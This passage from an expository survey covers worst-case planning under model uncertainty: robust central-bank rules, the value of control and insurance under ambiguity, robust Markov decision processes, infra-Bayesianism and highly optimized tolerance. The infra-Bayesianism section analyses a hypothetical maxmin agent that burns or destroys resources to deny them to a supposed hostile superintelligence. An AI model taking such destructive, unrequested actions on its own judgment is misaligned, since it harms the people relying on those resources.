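Barlevy shows that this happens for any range centred on a positive ρ, and that a bank which averaged over the possibilities would adjust its response in the same direction. In the example, a bank that thinks 0.3 and 0.9 equally likely sets a = 0.80, an even stronger response than the worst-case bank's. Persistent shocks do more damage, which is enough to produce the forceful response without any special attention to the worst case.

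In most models of the economy, today's miss affects tomorrow's unless the bank removes it. Suppose a fraction c of each miss carries over to the next period, the interest rate has effect b, and the bank dislikes squared misses and squared interest-rate moves equally. If the bank is sure that c = 0.9 and b = 1, it responds to a miss of 1 by moving the interest rate by 0.54. The table shows which response does best in the worst case when the bank doubts these values.

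| What the bank doubts | Response to a miss of 1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 |
| Carry-over, between 0.7 and 1.1 | 0.70 |
| Effect, between 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.62 |
| Effect, between 0.1 and 1.9 | 0.38 |
| Effect, between 0 and 2 | 0 |
| Carry-over (0.7 to 1.1) and effect (0.5 to 1.5) | 0.90 |

With a carry-over of 1.1, a miss grows if the bank leaves it alone, so the bank moves further to prevent this. A bank that fears its instrument is somewhat weak also moves it further, to compensate, but if the instrument might be nearly useless, the bank moves it less, because the move would have drawbacks and little benefit.

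As a rough rule, then, doubt about the instrument restrains action, especially when the instrument could be useless, harmful or much too strong. The exception is when the bank trusts the instrument to work but fears it is weak, which calls for larger moves. Doubt about how the system behaves when left alone can also intensify action, because in the worst case waiting does a lot of damage.

### What happened in an estimated model of the United States

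Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, compared several kinds of doubt within one model. The model has two equations, which Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson had estimated from quarterly American data. In one, inflation depends on its own past and on the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. In the other, the output gap depends on its own past and on the real interest rate. Inflation has no tendency to return to its target unless output moves, and raising the real interest rate by one percentage point lowers the next quarter's output gap by only about 0.1 points.

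The central bank in this model sets its interest rate by adding a multiple of inflation to a multiple of the output gap. The economist John Taylor suggested multiples of 1.5 for inflation and 0.5 for the output gap in 1993. Onatski and Stock searched for the best pair of multiples under different assumptions about how the model could be wrong.

| Errors the bank guards against | Response to inflation | Response to the output gap |
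|---|---|---|
| None | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Model errors and shocks together, judged by squared losses | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Model errors and shocks together, judged by the largest deviation | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Changing errors in all the model's coefficients | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Changing errors only in the links between interest rates, output and inflation | 3.0 | 1.73 |
| Errors that stay the same over time | falls toward 1 | about 1.6 |

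Most of the robust rules are more forceful than the ordinary one. Onatski and Stock explain that the worst case for the bank is an economy that is unstable when left alone and barely responds to policy. In the carry-over example, if a miss grows by 10 percent each period and the instrument's effect is only 0.1, any response below 1 lets the miss keep growing. A bank that prepares for such an economy causes needless volatility if its original model was about right.

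But in the last row, where the errors do not change over time, the robust response to inflation falls toward 1, below which the economy becomes unstable even if the model is correct. Onatski and Stock also studied a simplified version in which the bank doubts only how strongly output affects inflation. In that version, every rule that is optimal for a bank that trusts its model already withstands the largest error any rule can, so the bank does not need to become more forceful.

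The two most forceful rules are the weakest evidence about distrust of a model, because they guard against both model errors and shocks. Onatski and Stock note that an unlucky run of shocks can produce the worst case even if the model has no error. The rules in the lower rows deal with model errors alone, but the calculation for them mostly shows which rules keep the economy stable, without measuring how well they perform. When all the coefficients can change, no rule of this form can guarantee stability once the allowed errors exceed about 0.8 standard errors of the original estimates. Onatski and Stock regard changing errors in all the coefficients as the most realistic case, and in that case the response to inflation rises by less than a fifth.

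Moderate measurement errors in inflation and the output gap made little difference. They lowered the most forceful rule's response to inflation from about 6.4 to between 5.8 and 6.2.

### When households and firms look ahead

In Onatski and Stock's equations, people do not anticipate what the central bank will do. *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?* (Giannoni 2002) studies a model in which they do. Shocks move the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would keep output at its normal level. The bank could eliminate fluctuations in inflation and the output gap by matching these movements exactly, but it also dislikes large swings in interest rates, so it matches them only partly.

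The central bank in Giannoni's model is unsure how strongly spending reacts to interest rates and how strongly inflation reacts to output. He let each quantity vary within a 95 percent confidence interval and held the bank's response to the output gap at 0.5. This uncertainty raised the best response to inflation from 2.2 to 8.3.

The bank's worst case is an economy in which both reactions are strong. Strong reactions make the bank's own moves more powerful, but they also make the economy more sensitive to shocks. The first effect might favor smaller moves, but the second is larger because the bank moves its rate by less than the natural rate moves. In this model, the same parameters determine how the economy responds to the bank's rate and to shocks, so the bank cannot doubt one response without also doubting the other.

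The bank's behavior changes less than its rule does. The robust rule almost quadruples the response to inflation, but if the original estimates are correct, it raises the standard deviation of the interest rate by only about 19 percent. This is because a bank that commits to reacting strongly keeps inflation steadier and so has less to react to. The protection is also modest. The robust rule reduces the worst-case loss from 3.30 to 3.02 and raises the loss under the original estimates from 2.28 to 2.46, about 8 percent in each case.

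In *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, Giannoni (2006) gave the bank a more flexible rule and exposed it to more kinds of shock. The robust response to inflation was again stronger, at 1.42 instead of 0.64, and the bank also reacted more to changes in the output gap and to its own past interest rates. The worst-case loss fell by only about 1 percent.

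This result depends on what the bank knows about supply shocks. Some change how much the economy can efficiently produce, while others, such as a rise in the profit margins firms want, do not. If the bank is confident that most supply shocks are of the efficient kind, its worst case becomes an economy where spending reacts weakly to interest rates rather than strongly, and the robust rule becomes gentler than the ordinary one. With Giannoni's other numbers, the response to inflation would be about 0.59 and the response to a change in the output gap would fall from 0.33 to 0.23.

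Barlevy gives a small example in which "gentle" and "forceful" are not very useful descriptions. A central bank cares equally about inflation and the output gap, and a shock raises inflation by one point. The bank thinks it must lower output by one point to bring inflation down by one point, so it lets each miss its target by 0.5. If it fears that reducing inflation by one point could lower output by two points, it removes only 0.2 of the shock and lets inflation rise by 0.8. This policy stabilises output more firmly and inflation less firmly, so someone who watched only inflation would call the bank passive.

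These models are simple, and a bank that learns as it goes may do worse with a robust rule than the calculations suggest. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003) tested three robust rules in a simulated economy based on Sargent's account of how American inflation rose in the 1970s and later fell. The rules helped only when the approach to robustness suited the problem. The rule that made the fewest assumptions about how the model was wrong responded too strongly. Barlevy concludes from the whole literature that robust policy is not generally cautious or generally forceful, and that a policymaker has to solve each problem afresh.

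### Caution that people can see coming

Even where Brainard's formula applies, a central bank may be unable to act on it. Dupraz and colleagues point out that his model leaves out expectations. Suppose everyone foresees a shock that will lower inflation by one point. The bank is unsure of its instrument's effect, which has the same mean of 1 and variance of 0.25 as before, so it plans to offset only 80 percent of any fall. People know this, so they expect inflation to end up below target, and that expectation pushes it down further.

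In a simple version of the model, where inflation moves one for one with expected inflation, these effects settle when people expect inflation to be 0.25 points below target. The bank then faces a total fall in inflation of 1.25 points and offsets 80 percent of it by cutting the real interest rate by one point. A bank without doubts would cut by the same amount, but here inflation is still 0.25 points too low.

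Dupraz and colleagues call this a cautiousness bias, which arises because the bank takes expectations as given each time it decides, although its own habits shape them. They suggest that society might do better with a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than the public does, even though that banker would respond too strongly to unforeseen shocks. In their model, the bank averages over possible effects and does not use a worst-case rule. The argument is about the harm from a predictable reluctance to act, so it would also apply to a bank that does use a worst-case rule and moves less because it fears its instrument is too strong.

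### Are these the right doubts?

Christopher Sims also argues, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, that economists doing this research examined minor doubts closely while making dogmatic assumptions about major ones. They asked how policy should change if a coefficient was slightly wrong, but not whether steady inflation raises or lowers output in the long run, or whether an economy could fall into a deflationary spiral that a central bank cannot stop because interest rates are already near zero.

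Part of his argument is mathematical. Economists usually write these models in terms of departures from normal conditions, and assume that they know what those conditions are. Suppose Brainard's bank must offset a constant upward pressure of 10 on inflation as well as occasional shocks of 1. With k = 1 and v = 0.25, doubt about the instrument reduces the bank's response to a shock from 1 to 0.8. It also reduces the bank's usual setting from 10 to 8, a change ten times as large. A model of departures alone omits this larger effect. Giannoni's 2002 paper openly assumes that the bank knows the economy's normal state.

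Sims regards worst-case rules as shortcuts, and thinks a central bank has less excuse for shortcuts than someone buying a washing machine. Onatski and Stock defend the worst-case approach. They argue that averaging over models requires probabilities for many coefficients, which policymakers cannot realistically supply. A bank may also fear a breakdown whose source it cannot identify and to which it cannot assign a probability. Sims replies that Rudebusch had already done the averaging in models as large as those researchers were using for robust control. Barlevy regards the choice between the two approaches as a matter of taste.

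Sims's complaint about neglected doubts is harder to answer, but it is not really an objection to worst-case rules, because a bank that averaged over the same narrow set of models would overlook the same dangers. The complaint does limit what the calculations can establish. Including a large risk, such as a deflationary spiral, could change a rule by more than any of the coefficient errors did.

### What central bankers have taken from this

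*Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, a speech Jefferson (2024) gave as vice chair of the Federal Reserve, describes both kinds of response. In the late 1990s, unemployment was low enough that many forecasters expected inflation to rise. Fed chairman Alan Greenspan suspected that productivity was growing faster than the data showed, and he repeatedly persuaded his colleagues to wait one more meeting. Inflation fell below 2 percent, and Jefferson treats the episode as an example of Brainard's logic.

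In 2008 the Fed did the opposite. It had been lowering interest rates in steps and paused in June because inflation was rising. When the financial crisis worsened in September, it quickly cut rates almost to zero and took extraordinary measures to support the financial system. Jefferson thinks the Fed acted more assertively because it knew rates might stay at their lower limit for a long time, leaving it less able to respond later.

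He concludes that the right response depends on the circumstances, although ambiguity aversion often calls for stronger action than a bank would take under certainty. On persistent inflation, he finds that ambiguity aversion, robust control and averaging over models all tend to favour a stronger response, which agrees with Barlevy's example.

Because interest rates have a lower limit, a central bank also has reason to keep room to cut them. If it aims for 3 percent inflation instead of 2, and real interest rates are unchanged, its usual interest rate is one percentage point higher and it can cut by one more point in a crisis. The bank thus accumulates control, since it has more room to act without reacting more strongly to any particular piece of news. Sims's warning that a very low inflation target could leave a central bank powerless supports keeping this extra room. The harm from a higher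 target is also uncertain, because Sims finds weak evidence that modestly higher inflation reduces growth and weak evidence that it increases growth.

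## Theory of control: when planning for the worst case rewards control over the environment

A central bank that keeps room to cut interest rates holds some control in reserve. The theories of betting and investing leave this option out because their investors take the odds as given. Many agents can also change the odds, for instance by testing a part before installing it or raising a dam before the rains. An agent that plans as if nature were adversarial has a particular reason to do so, because anything that removes the worst models makes a plan more valuable to it, even if the average outcome stays the same.

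### What control is worth

Suppose a project pays 100 if it succeeds, and the agent knows only that the chance of success is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the agent's utility is linear in money and it follows the maxmin rule, it values the project at 20. Fixing the chance at 0.5 would raise that value to 50, so the agent would pay up to 30 to do so. An agent that maximises expected utility and puts the average chance at 0.5 already values the project at 50, so it would pay nothing to fix the chance there.

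Before paying, the maxmin agent expected between 20 and 80, depending on the model. After paying 30 for control, it expects 20 under every model. It has hedged by acquiring control, and has less money as a result. Agents that are less averse to ambiguity pay less for control. For example, an agent with smooth ambiguity preferences, equal weights on 0.2 and 0.8, and φ(x) = −exp(−x/100) pays about 4.4.

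A trusting agent also pays for control that raises its average payoff. If the payment guaranteed a chance of at least 0.5, instead of exactly 0.5, an agent that thought every chance from 0.2 to 0.8 equally likely would pay up to 7.5, while the maxmin agent would still pay up to 30.

The maxmin agent values control most when it cannot sell, insure or diversify. If someone offers 45 for the project, the agent can sell, so fixing the chance is worth only 5 to it. If a second project pays 100 exactly when this one fails, and the agent can swap half of its project for half of that one, it gets 50 whatever happens and has no use for control, like someone who splits her stake between red and black on Ellsberg's unknown urn.

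All this assumes that the control works. Suppose instead that it works with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and that when it fails the chance of success is again anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The worst case is now

0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 23

which is only 3 more than the project was worth without control. The agent that would have paid 30 pays at most 3.

The most a maxmin agent will pay for control is the lowest probability that the control works, multiplied by the gain if it does. Doubt about the environment raises the gain, while doubt about the control lowers that probability. An agent that distrusts its models in general has both doubts. Suppose d measures both, so that the project's chance of success lies within d of 0.5 and the control works with a probability of at least 1 − 2d. The agent will then pay up to 100 × d(1 − 2d).

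| d | Project's chance of success | Lowest chance that the control works | Most the agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with moderate doubts buys the most control. The exact peak depends on how quickly doubt about the model and doubt about the tools grow together, which differs from case to case, but the results at both ends of the table are general. An agent without doubts has no reason to buy control because it already expects an average of 0.5, and an agent following the maxmin rule won't buy a tool that may never work.

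### Smaller losses and less likely losses

In the economics of insurance, self-protection is an investment that makes a loss less likely, and self-insurance is one that makes it less severe (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, *Prevention and Precaution*). Raising a dam is self-protection because it gives a town some control over whether a flood happens. Moving the town's pumps to higher ground is self-insurance because it only reduces the damage.

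Alary, Gollier and Treich (2013), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, find that ambiguity aversion raises the demand for self-insurance but may lower the demand for self-protection. They use smooth ambiguity preferences, and in most of their results only the probability of one bad event is uncertain.

An example with maxmin preferences shows why. A household has $100, would lose $50 in a flood, and has logarithmic utility. The table gives the most it would pay for each of three small improvements, first if it trusts a flood probability of 0.30 and then if it thinks the probability could be anything from 0.10 to 0.50.

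| Improvement | Trusts 0.30 | Maxmin, 0.10 to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is $1 smaller | $0.46 | $0.67 |
| Every possible probability falls by one percentage point | $0.54 | $0.46 |
| Every possible probability falls by 1 percent of itself | $0.16 | $0.23 |

The maxmin household acts as if the flood had a probability of 0.50. This makes it value a smaller loss more, since a smaller loss helps only in a flood. But it becomes less willing to pay to cut the probability by one point. The benefit of that cut is one point times the gap in utility between a dry year and a flooded one, and this gap does not depend on how likely the flood is. However, the household pays in both kinds of year, and a dollar matters twice as much after a flood, so the payment reduces its expected utility more when it thinks floods are more likely.

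In the last row, the household again pays more. Alary and colleagues discuss a 2011 paper in which Snow proved that ambiguity aversion increases self-protection when effort cuts every possible probability in the same proportion. A proportional cut lowers high probabilities more than low ones, so it narrows the range of possible probabilities. The one-point cut lowers the range without narrowing it.

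The result that self-protection falls also requires that the household become less risk averse as it gets richer and that the bad event leave it poor enough. Within these limits, the theory supports the idea that distrust makes people pay for protection that narrows the doubt or pays off in the outcome they fear, but not the more general idea that it makes them seek control over events.

Ambiguity-averse people may even protect themselves more against a loss whose probability is in doubt than against one whose probability they know. In another example by Alary and colleagues, a very ambiguity-averse person has 3 and could lose 0, 1 or 2. She gives equal weight to two models. In one, she loses 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the other, she loses 2 half the time, and 0 or 1 a quarter of the time each. She buys insurance that pays 0.41 after the smaller loss and 1.63 after the larger one,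 so she ends up richer after the larger loss than after the smaller one.

### Paying before the danger arrives

In these models, people invest in protection at the moment the uncertainty resolves. Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, objects that they usually do so much earlier, as when a young person takes up sport to avoid a heart attack in old age. The effort then comes out of income that is certain, so ambiguity aversion affects only the benefit of protection, not its cost.

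Suppose the household has a secure $100 this year, pays for the improvement now, and faces the flood next year. It cares equally about the two years. It pays 69 cents for a one-point cut in the probability whether it trusts 0.30 or follows the maxmin rule, so the reluctance disappears. For a cut of 1 percent in every probability, the trusting household pays 21 cents and the maxmin household pays 35. To make the loss $1 smaller, the trusting household pays 59 cents and the maxmin household pays 99.

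With smooth preferences, the effort people put into self-protection also depends on whether they become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off, the property that encourages precautionary saving. Berger shows that if they do, they put in more effort than an ambiguity-neutral person when self-protection leaves the amount of ambiguity unchanged. If their aversion is constant, they put in the same effort as an ambiguity-neutral person. When effort reduces ambiguity, both kinds of people put in more than an ambiguity-neutral person.

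Berger considers it implausible that effort would increase ambiguity, and his disagreement with Alary and colleagues matters most here. His view is reasonable for exercise, brakes and smoke alarms, whose effects people know well. It is less convincing for a new vaccine or an untried flood barrier, which may lower the probability of harm by a lot or hardly at all. A buyer replaces uncertainty about the danger with uncertainty about the remedy, and she cannot tell from timing alone which is larger.

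### Protection that may fail

Insurance is a good example of a remedy that may fail, because insurers go bankrupt and dispute claims. Peter and Ying (2020), in *Do you trust your insurer?*, find that ambiguity-averse people buy less cover when they are unsure how likely the insurer is to pay, and that the more averse they are, the less they buy. A 2017 draft of the paper shows that they also buy less under the maxmin rule.

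Suppose the household now knows that the flood has a probability of 0.30. Cover costs 27 cents per dollar, a fair price if the insurer honours 90 percent of valid claims. A household that trusts the 90 percent figure buys about $45 of cover. One that thinks the insurer might honour anything from 80 to 100 percent of claims buys about $30. In the worst case, there is a flood and the insurer refuses to pay, so the household loses both the $50 and the premium. Buying more cover increases that loss because it raises the premium.

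This is a milder form of the fall from 30 to 3. It also means that the same attitude can encourage or discourage the same purchase. If people trust the insurer, doubt about the flood encourages them to insure. When the insurer may not pay, Peter and Ying find that doubt about the loss can raise or lower demand, because insurance no longer removes the outcome people fear most. They expect much the same result for self-insurance and leave the question open for self-protection.

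When it becomes more ambiguous whether an insurer will pay, a person who thinks refusal unlikely may buy more cover rather than less, to make herself better off in general. Peter and Ying give conditions on preferences that rule this out.

### Planning over many steps

An agent that acts repeatedly can also choose what situation it will be in when something goes wrong. The standard model of this kind of planning is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions the agent can take, the rewards, and the transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action leads from one state to another. In the robust version, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities belong to some set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treats the problem as a game between the agent and an opponent who picks the probabilities from that set.

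The usual assumption is that nature can choose the worst probabilities for each state and action separately, whatever it chooses elsewhere. Researchers call such a set rectangular, as economists do for the sets that keep a saver to her plan. The agent can then work backwards from the value of later states, using

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of { r(s, a) + β E_p[V(s′)] }

where r is the reward, β the discount factor, s′ the next state, and P(s, a) the set of possible probabilities after action a in state s. Without an assumption of this kind the problem becomes much harder. As *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes, even finding the worst case for one given policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every large problem.

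Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 earns 10 a year until a breakdown permanently ends its income. The yearly chance of a breakdown is somewhere between 5 and 15 percent at its present site and exactly 10 percent at a second site. In the worst case, the present site is worth 42.6 and the second is worth 52.6, so a maxmin agent would pay up to about 10 to move. An agent that trusts an estimate of 10 percent for both sites would pay nothing.

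The agent cannot shrink the set of probabilities at the first site, but it can make its ignorance about that site irrelevant by moving to the second. If the second site also had a range of 5 to 15 percent, moving would gain nothing. Worst-case planning therefore rewards control only when the agent understands some places or actions better than others.

Whether spare capacity is worth having depends on how closely nature's choices are linked. Suppose the reservoir manager relies on a well that, according to her model, has a 0.9 chance of working through a dry summer. She could drill a second well, which would work or fail independently of the first once both wells' probabilities are fixed. The table shows how much the second well raises the worst-case chance that at least one works.

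| Lowest chance she considers for a well | Gain if both wells may be that bad | Gain if only one may be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (she trusts her model) | 9 points | 9 points |
| 0.5 | 25 points | 45 points |
| 0.05 | 4.75 points | 85.5 points |

In the middle column, which uses a rectangular set, moderate distrust nearly triples the value of the spare well. Extreme distrust makes the spare worth less than it is to a manager with no doubts, because both wells will probably fail in the worst case. In the last column, nature can spoil only one well, and the spare becomes more valuable the more she distrusts her model. Grand-Clément covers a family of sets with this kind of limit under the name "lightning does not strike twice".

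Other uncertainty sets link states without limiting how many can go wrong. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes models in which the transition probabilities are related across some states and separate in the rest. A drought that dries up every well in a valley links the wells in this way, so digging a third or fourth would help little. An agent therefore has good reason to accumulate backups if it fears independent faults, but would do better to look for a different source of water if it fears a common cause.

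### Infra-Bayesianism

A robust Markov decision process still requires the agent to list every state and put limits on every probability. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is a learning theory for agents whose environment is too complicated to model this way. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world and revises them as evidence arrives. If the world contains the agent itself, or other agents at least as complex, every complete description the agent can store is wrong.

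In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be incomplete. For an endless string of bits, one hypothesis might specify a coin that generates the even-numbered bits and leave the odd-numbered ones entirely open. A hypothesis is therefore a set of environments, and the agent applies the maxmin rule within it. It also gives each hypothesis a weight ζ, and ranks a policy π by the weighted average

V(π) = Σ ζ_i × min over e in B_i of E[U | π, e]

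where B_i is the set of environments in hypothesis i. The agent is an ordinary Bayesian about which hypothesis is right, and a maxmin agent about whatever that hypothesis leaves open.

When an agent learns within a set of environments, and its observation had a 50 percent chance in one and a 1 percent chance in another, it multiplies everything in the first by 0.5 and everything in the second by 0.01. It does not scale the results back up. This alone would make the second environment look terrible only because little of its value is left, so the agent adds back the utility it would have had in each environment if it had observed something else. With this correction, it carries out the plan it made at the start, unlike the maxmin saver who abandons her plan in an unsurprising year.

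If a pessimistic agent can learn a class of hypotheses, and one of them is true of its environment, then with enough patience it is guaranteed at least the worst-case utility under that hypothesis. Some readers have asked why the agent should use maxmin rather than a milder rule. Kosoy replies that assuming the best case provides no comparable guarantee. The theorems cover idealised agents, not trained AI systems.

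Some hypotheses cannot be learned. Suppose an agent must predict coin flips. If the coin's bias is fixed, the agent can estimate it from past flips and do well in the long run. If the bias can change arbitrarily from flip to flip, past flips give no information about the next one, and no strategy helps. An agent that plans for the second case gains nothing from gathering data, however much it distrusts its models.

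### Denying resources to nature

People who work on the theory often call adversarial nature Murphy, after Murphy's law. In an online discussion, a reader asked what could limit Murphy in a way that depends on the agent's actions, and concluded that the limits must involve resources that Murphy uses up. The reader worried that a maxmin agent might then want to destroy resources to keep Murphy from using them.

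A developer of the theory replied that Murphy is only a name for the minimum in the formula, not an enemy whose supplies the agent could cut off. A construction for problems with a perfect predictor illustrates this, because it controls where the minimum falls by assigning utility to the agent, which would not work on a real enemy. Suppose a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box with $1,000 in it. The set of environments includes some in which the prediction is wrong. The theory assigns infinite utility to those cases, so the minimum never falls on them, and the agent leaves the $1,000 behind.

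The reader then proposed a harder case, a hidden and hostile superintelligence that needs energy to do harm, so that burning energy would limit the damage. The developer answered with two hypotheses, one in which the possible harm grows with the energy available and one in which the world is ordinary. Suppose acting normally is worth 0 under the hostile hypothesis and 1 under the ordinary one, while burning the energy is worth 0.5 under both. The agent acts normally unless it gives the hostile hypothesis a weight above one half. If burning the energy reduced its utility in the ordinary world by only a tenth, to 0.9, it would burn the energy once that weight exceeded one sixth.

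Maxmin does not by itself favour destroying resources, but an agent that seriously believes resources are dangerous will get rid of some. This can be sensible, as when a reservoir manager releases stored water before a storm to reduce the risk of a flood.

The result depends heavily on the weights, however. If the agent put both possibilities into a single set without weights, acting normally would be worth 0 in the worst case and burning the energy would be worth 0.5. The agent would then burn the energy however far-fetched the hostile superintelligence was.

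### Hypotheses that drop out

Weighting hypotheses also limits the effect of the agent's bleakest ones. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.95 to an ordinary world, in which one policy is worth 0.6 and another 0.5, and a weight of 0.05 to a world in which every policy is worth 0. The policies' weighted values are 0.57 and 0.475, so the agent still prefers the first. A hypothesis under which every policy has the same value, whether low or high, adds the same amount to each weighted value and so cannot affect the choice.

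One critic pointed out that few disasters make every action equal. If a meteor is about to hit, saying goodbye to one's family is still better than going to work. Suppose work is worth 1 without a meteor and 0 with one, while saying goodbye is worth 0.1 without a meteor and 0.01 with one. An agent with a single set containing both cases compares the worst-case values, 0 for work and 0.01 for goodbyes, and always chooses goodbyes. An agent that gives the ordinary world a weight of 0.95, and a hypothesis that allows a meteor a weight of 0.05, values work at 0.95 and goodbyes at about 0.1, so it goes to work. It might still phone its parents, since that would sacrifice little.

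This improves on maxmin over one large set, but it requires the agent to assign a weight to the ordinary world. Someone who adopted worst-case reasoning because she could not supply probabilities may feel that she must supply them after all.

### When only inaction is left

If the set of models is wide enough, every action has the same worst case, so planning for the worst case doesn't help the agent choose. Suppose an agent playing an unfamiliar game knows only that each move leads to some legal chess position. Checkmate is a legal position, so the worst case for every move is that the agent is checkmated.

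*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one action is better but the maxmin rule gives no reason to prefer it. An agent in a state with no reward wants to reach a state with a reward of 1 per period. One action gets it there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. At ξ = 0 neither action works, so both are worth 0 in the worst case. At ξ = 0.25, with a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the better action is worth 4.5 and always taking the other is worth 2.9.

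Abate and colleagues add a second test. Among the policies with the best worst case, the agent should choose one for which no other policy does at least as well under every model and better under some. Such a policy always exists, and here it is the better action. They argue that nature often does not react to the agent's plans, as the wind does not react to a drone's flight plan, so performance in the other cases deserves some attention.

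The second test only breaks ties. If the agent could also stay put for free, and the better action cost a cent, acting would lose a cent in the worst case, so the agent would do nothing. The worry about very wide uncertainty is that the agent can find, for every costly action, a model in which that action achieves nothing, and so it never acts. A central bank that is unsure of the sign of its instrument's effect leaves the instrument unchanged for a similar reason.

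The argument assumes that doing nothing is no worse than the worst result of acting. Someone in a burning house who doubts every exit should still try one if staying is certain to kill her and some exit has even a small guaranteed chance of being clear. If she cannot rule out that every exit is blocked, the maxmin rule gives her no reason to try one.

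## Engineered systems: protection against expected disturbances and fragility to others

Worst-case planning protects an agent only against the models it has considered. Engineers have long worried about other failures, because nobody can fully describe the conditions an aircraft or a power grid will face. In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle argue that systems built to withstand particular disturbances tend to become very sensitive to others. They call such systems "robust yet fragile" and claim that the two properties are inevitably linked.

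### A forest with firebreaks

*Highly optimized tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) presents the theory of that name, and its main example is an imaginary forest on a square grid, where each cell holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell, and the forester knows how likely it is to land on each. If the cell holds a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it by a chain of neighbouring trees. The forester wants as many trees as possible to survive on average.

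If she plants at random, she does well until trees fill about 59 percent of the cells. Above that density, a single connected cluster spans the forest and one spark can destroy most of it. She can plant far more densely if she chooses the cells carefully. In a shorter paper, also called *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle simulated a 32-by-32 grid where most sparks fell near one corner. They added trees one at a time, always in the cell that raised the expected yield most. At the best density, trees on average survived on more than 90 percent of the cells.

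The good designs contain lines of empty cells that act as firebreaks. Because firebreaks use up land, the forester places them close together where sparks are common and far apart where sparks are rare. Most fires are then small, but a spark in a quiet area burns a large patch. The sizes of the fires roughly follow a power law, meaning that the chance of a fire of at least size l is proportional to

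l^(−α)

Fires at least 100 times as large are a tenth as common if the exponent α is 1/2 and a thousandth as common if it is 3/2.

This forest withstands the sparks that the forester expected, but a single tree growing in a firebreak lets a fire through to the next patch. If sparks instead fall evenly over the whole forest, large fires become more likely than small ones, because most of the land lies in large patches. Small changes hardly affect a randomly planted forest, and its losses do not depend on where sparks fall, but it yields far less. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers often accept a yield somewhat below the maximum to protect against such flaws. They also warn that the model is "at best remotely connected with forest management".

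### Two hazards and ten units of protection

In *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, Doyle and Carlson (2000) reduced the problem to the probability of each hazard, the loss it causes and the resources that limit the loss. A small version of their model shows what distrust changes. A designer has 10 units of protection to divide between two hazards with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a hazard with r units of protection against it causes a loss of 1/r. If the designer trusts the probabilities, she minimises

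0.9/r₁ + 0.1/r₂

where r₁ + r₂ = 10. At the best division, one more unit would reduce the expected loss by the same amount wherever she put it. This requires 0.9/r₁² = 0.1/r₂², so r₁ is three times r₂. She puts 7.5 units against the likely hazard and 2.5 against the unlikely one, and her expected loss is 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16.

The unlikely hazard causes a loss of 0.40 when it strikes, three times the loss from the likely one, because she chose to protect less against it. The same reasoning, applied to many hazards of different probabilities, leads to the power law.

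If she has the two probabilities reversed, her expected loss is 0.1/7.5 + 0.9/2.5 = 0.37. A worst-case designer who considers both possibilities puts 5 units against each hazard and has an expected loss of 0.20 either way. This is a complete hedge, and it raises the expected loss by only 0.04 if the original probabilities are right.

Now suppose each designer can choose how much protection to buy, at 0.016 a unit. With R units divided in the best way, the expected loss is 1.6/R for the trusting designer and 2/R for the worst-case designer. Adding the cost of protection, 0.016R, and minimising the total gives R = 10 for the trusting designer and about 11.2 for the worst-case designer. The worst-case designer buys 1.9 fewer units against the likely hazard and 3.1 more against the unlikely one. Distrust therefore mostly changes how protection is divided, and increases the total amount by only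 12 percent.

Distrusting the model adds more total protection when there are more possible hazards. Suppose a designer who trusts her model gives one of ten hazards a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the others. She buys 15 units of protection and puts half of them against the likely hazard. A worst-case designer who thinks any of the ten could be the likely one buys 25 units and puts 2.5 against each. An agent that cannot tell which of many dangers it faces therefore has a much stronger reason to accumulate, provided that each danger needs its own protection.

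### What it costs to avoid the largest losses

A forester can also dislike large fires without doubting her model. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, give her the utility function

u(s) = (1 − s)^a/a

where s is the fraction of the forest that burns. At a = 1 she cares only about the average loss. Lower values of a make her more risk averse, and below zero she treats the loss of the whole forest as infinitely bad.

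Their derivation holds the total area of firebreaks fixed, so the forester can only rearrange them. A risk-averse forester moves some of them to areas where fires rarely start, to break up the largest patches. Small fires still follow the power law, but very large ones become much rarer. In simulations on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the mean yield was 0.904 at a = 1, 0.900 at a = −3 and 0.888 at a = −5. The forester therefore gives up little yield in this model, although Newman and colleagues say the loss could be larger in others. Because the total area is fixed, the derivation does not show whether she would build more firebreaks if she could.

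Newman and colleagues also conjecture that the cautious design is more robust to gaps in firebreaks and changes in where sparks fall, because its largest patches are smaller. The two-hazard example supports this. The table adds a designer who trusts the probabilities but minimises the average squared loss, which gives extra weight to large losses. All three designers have 10 units.

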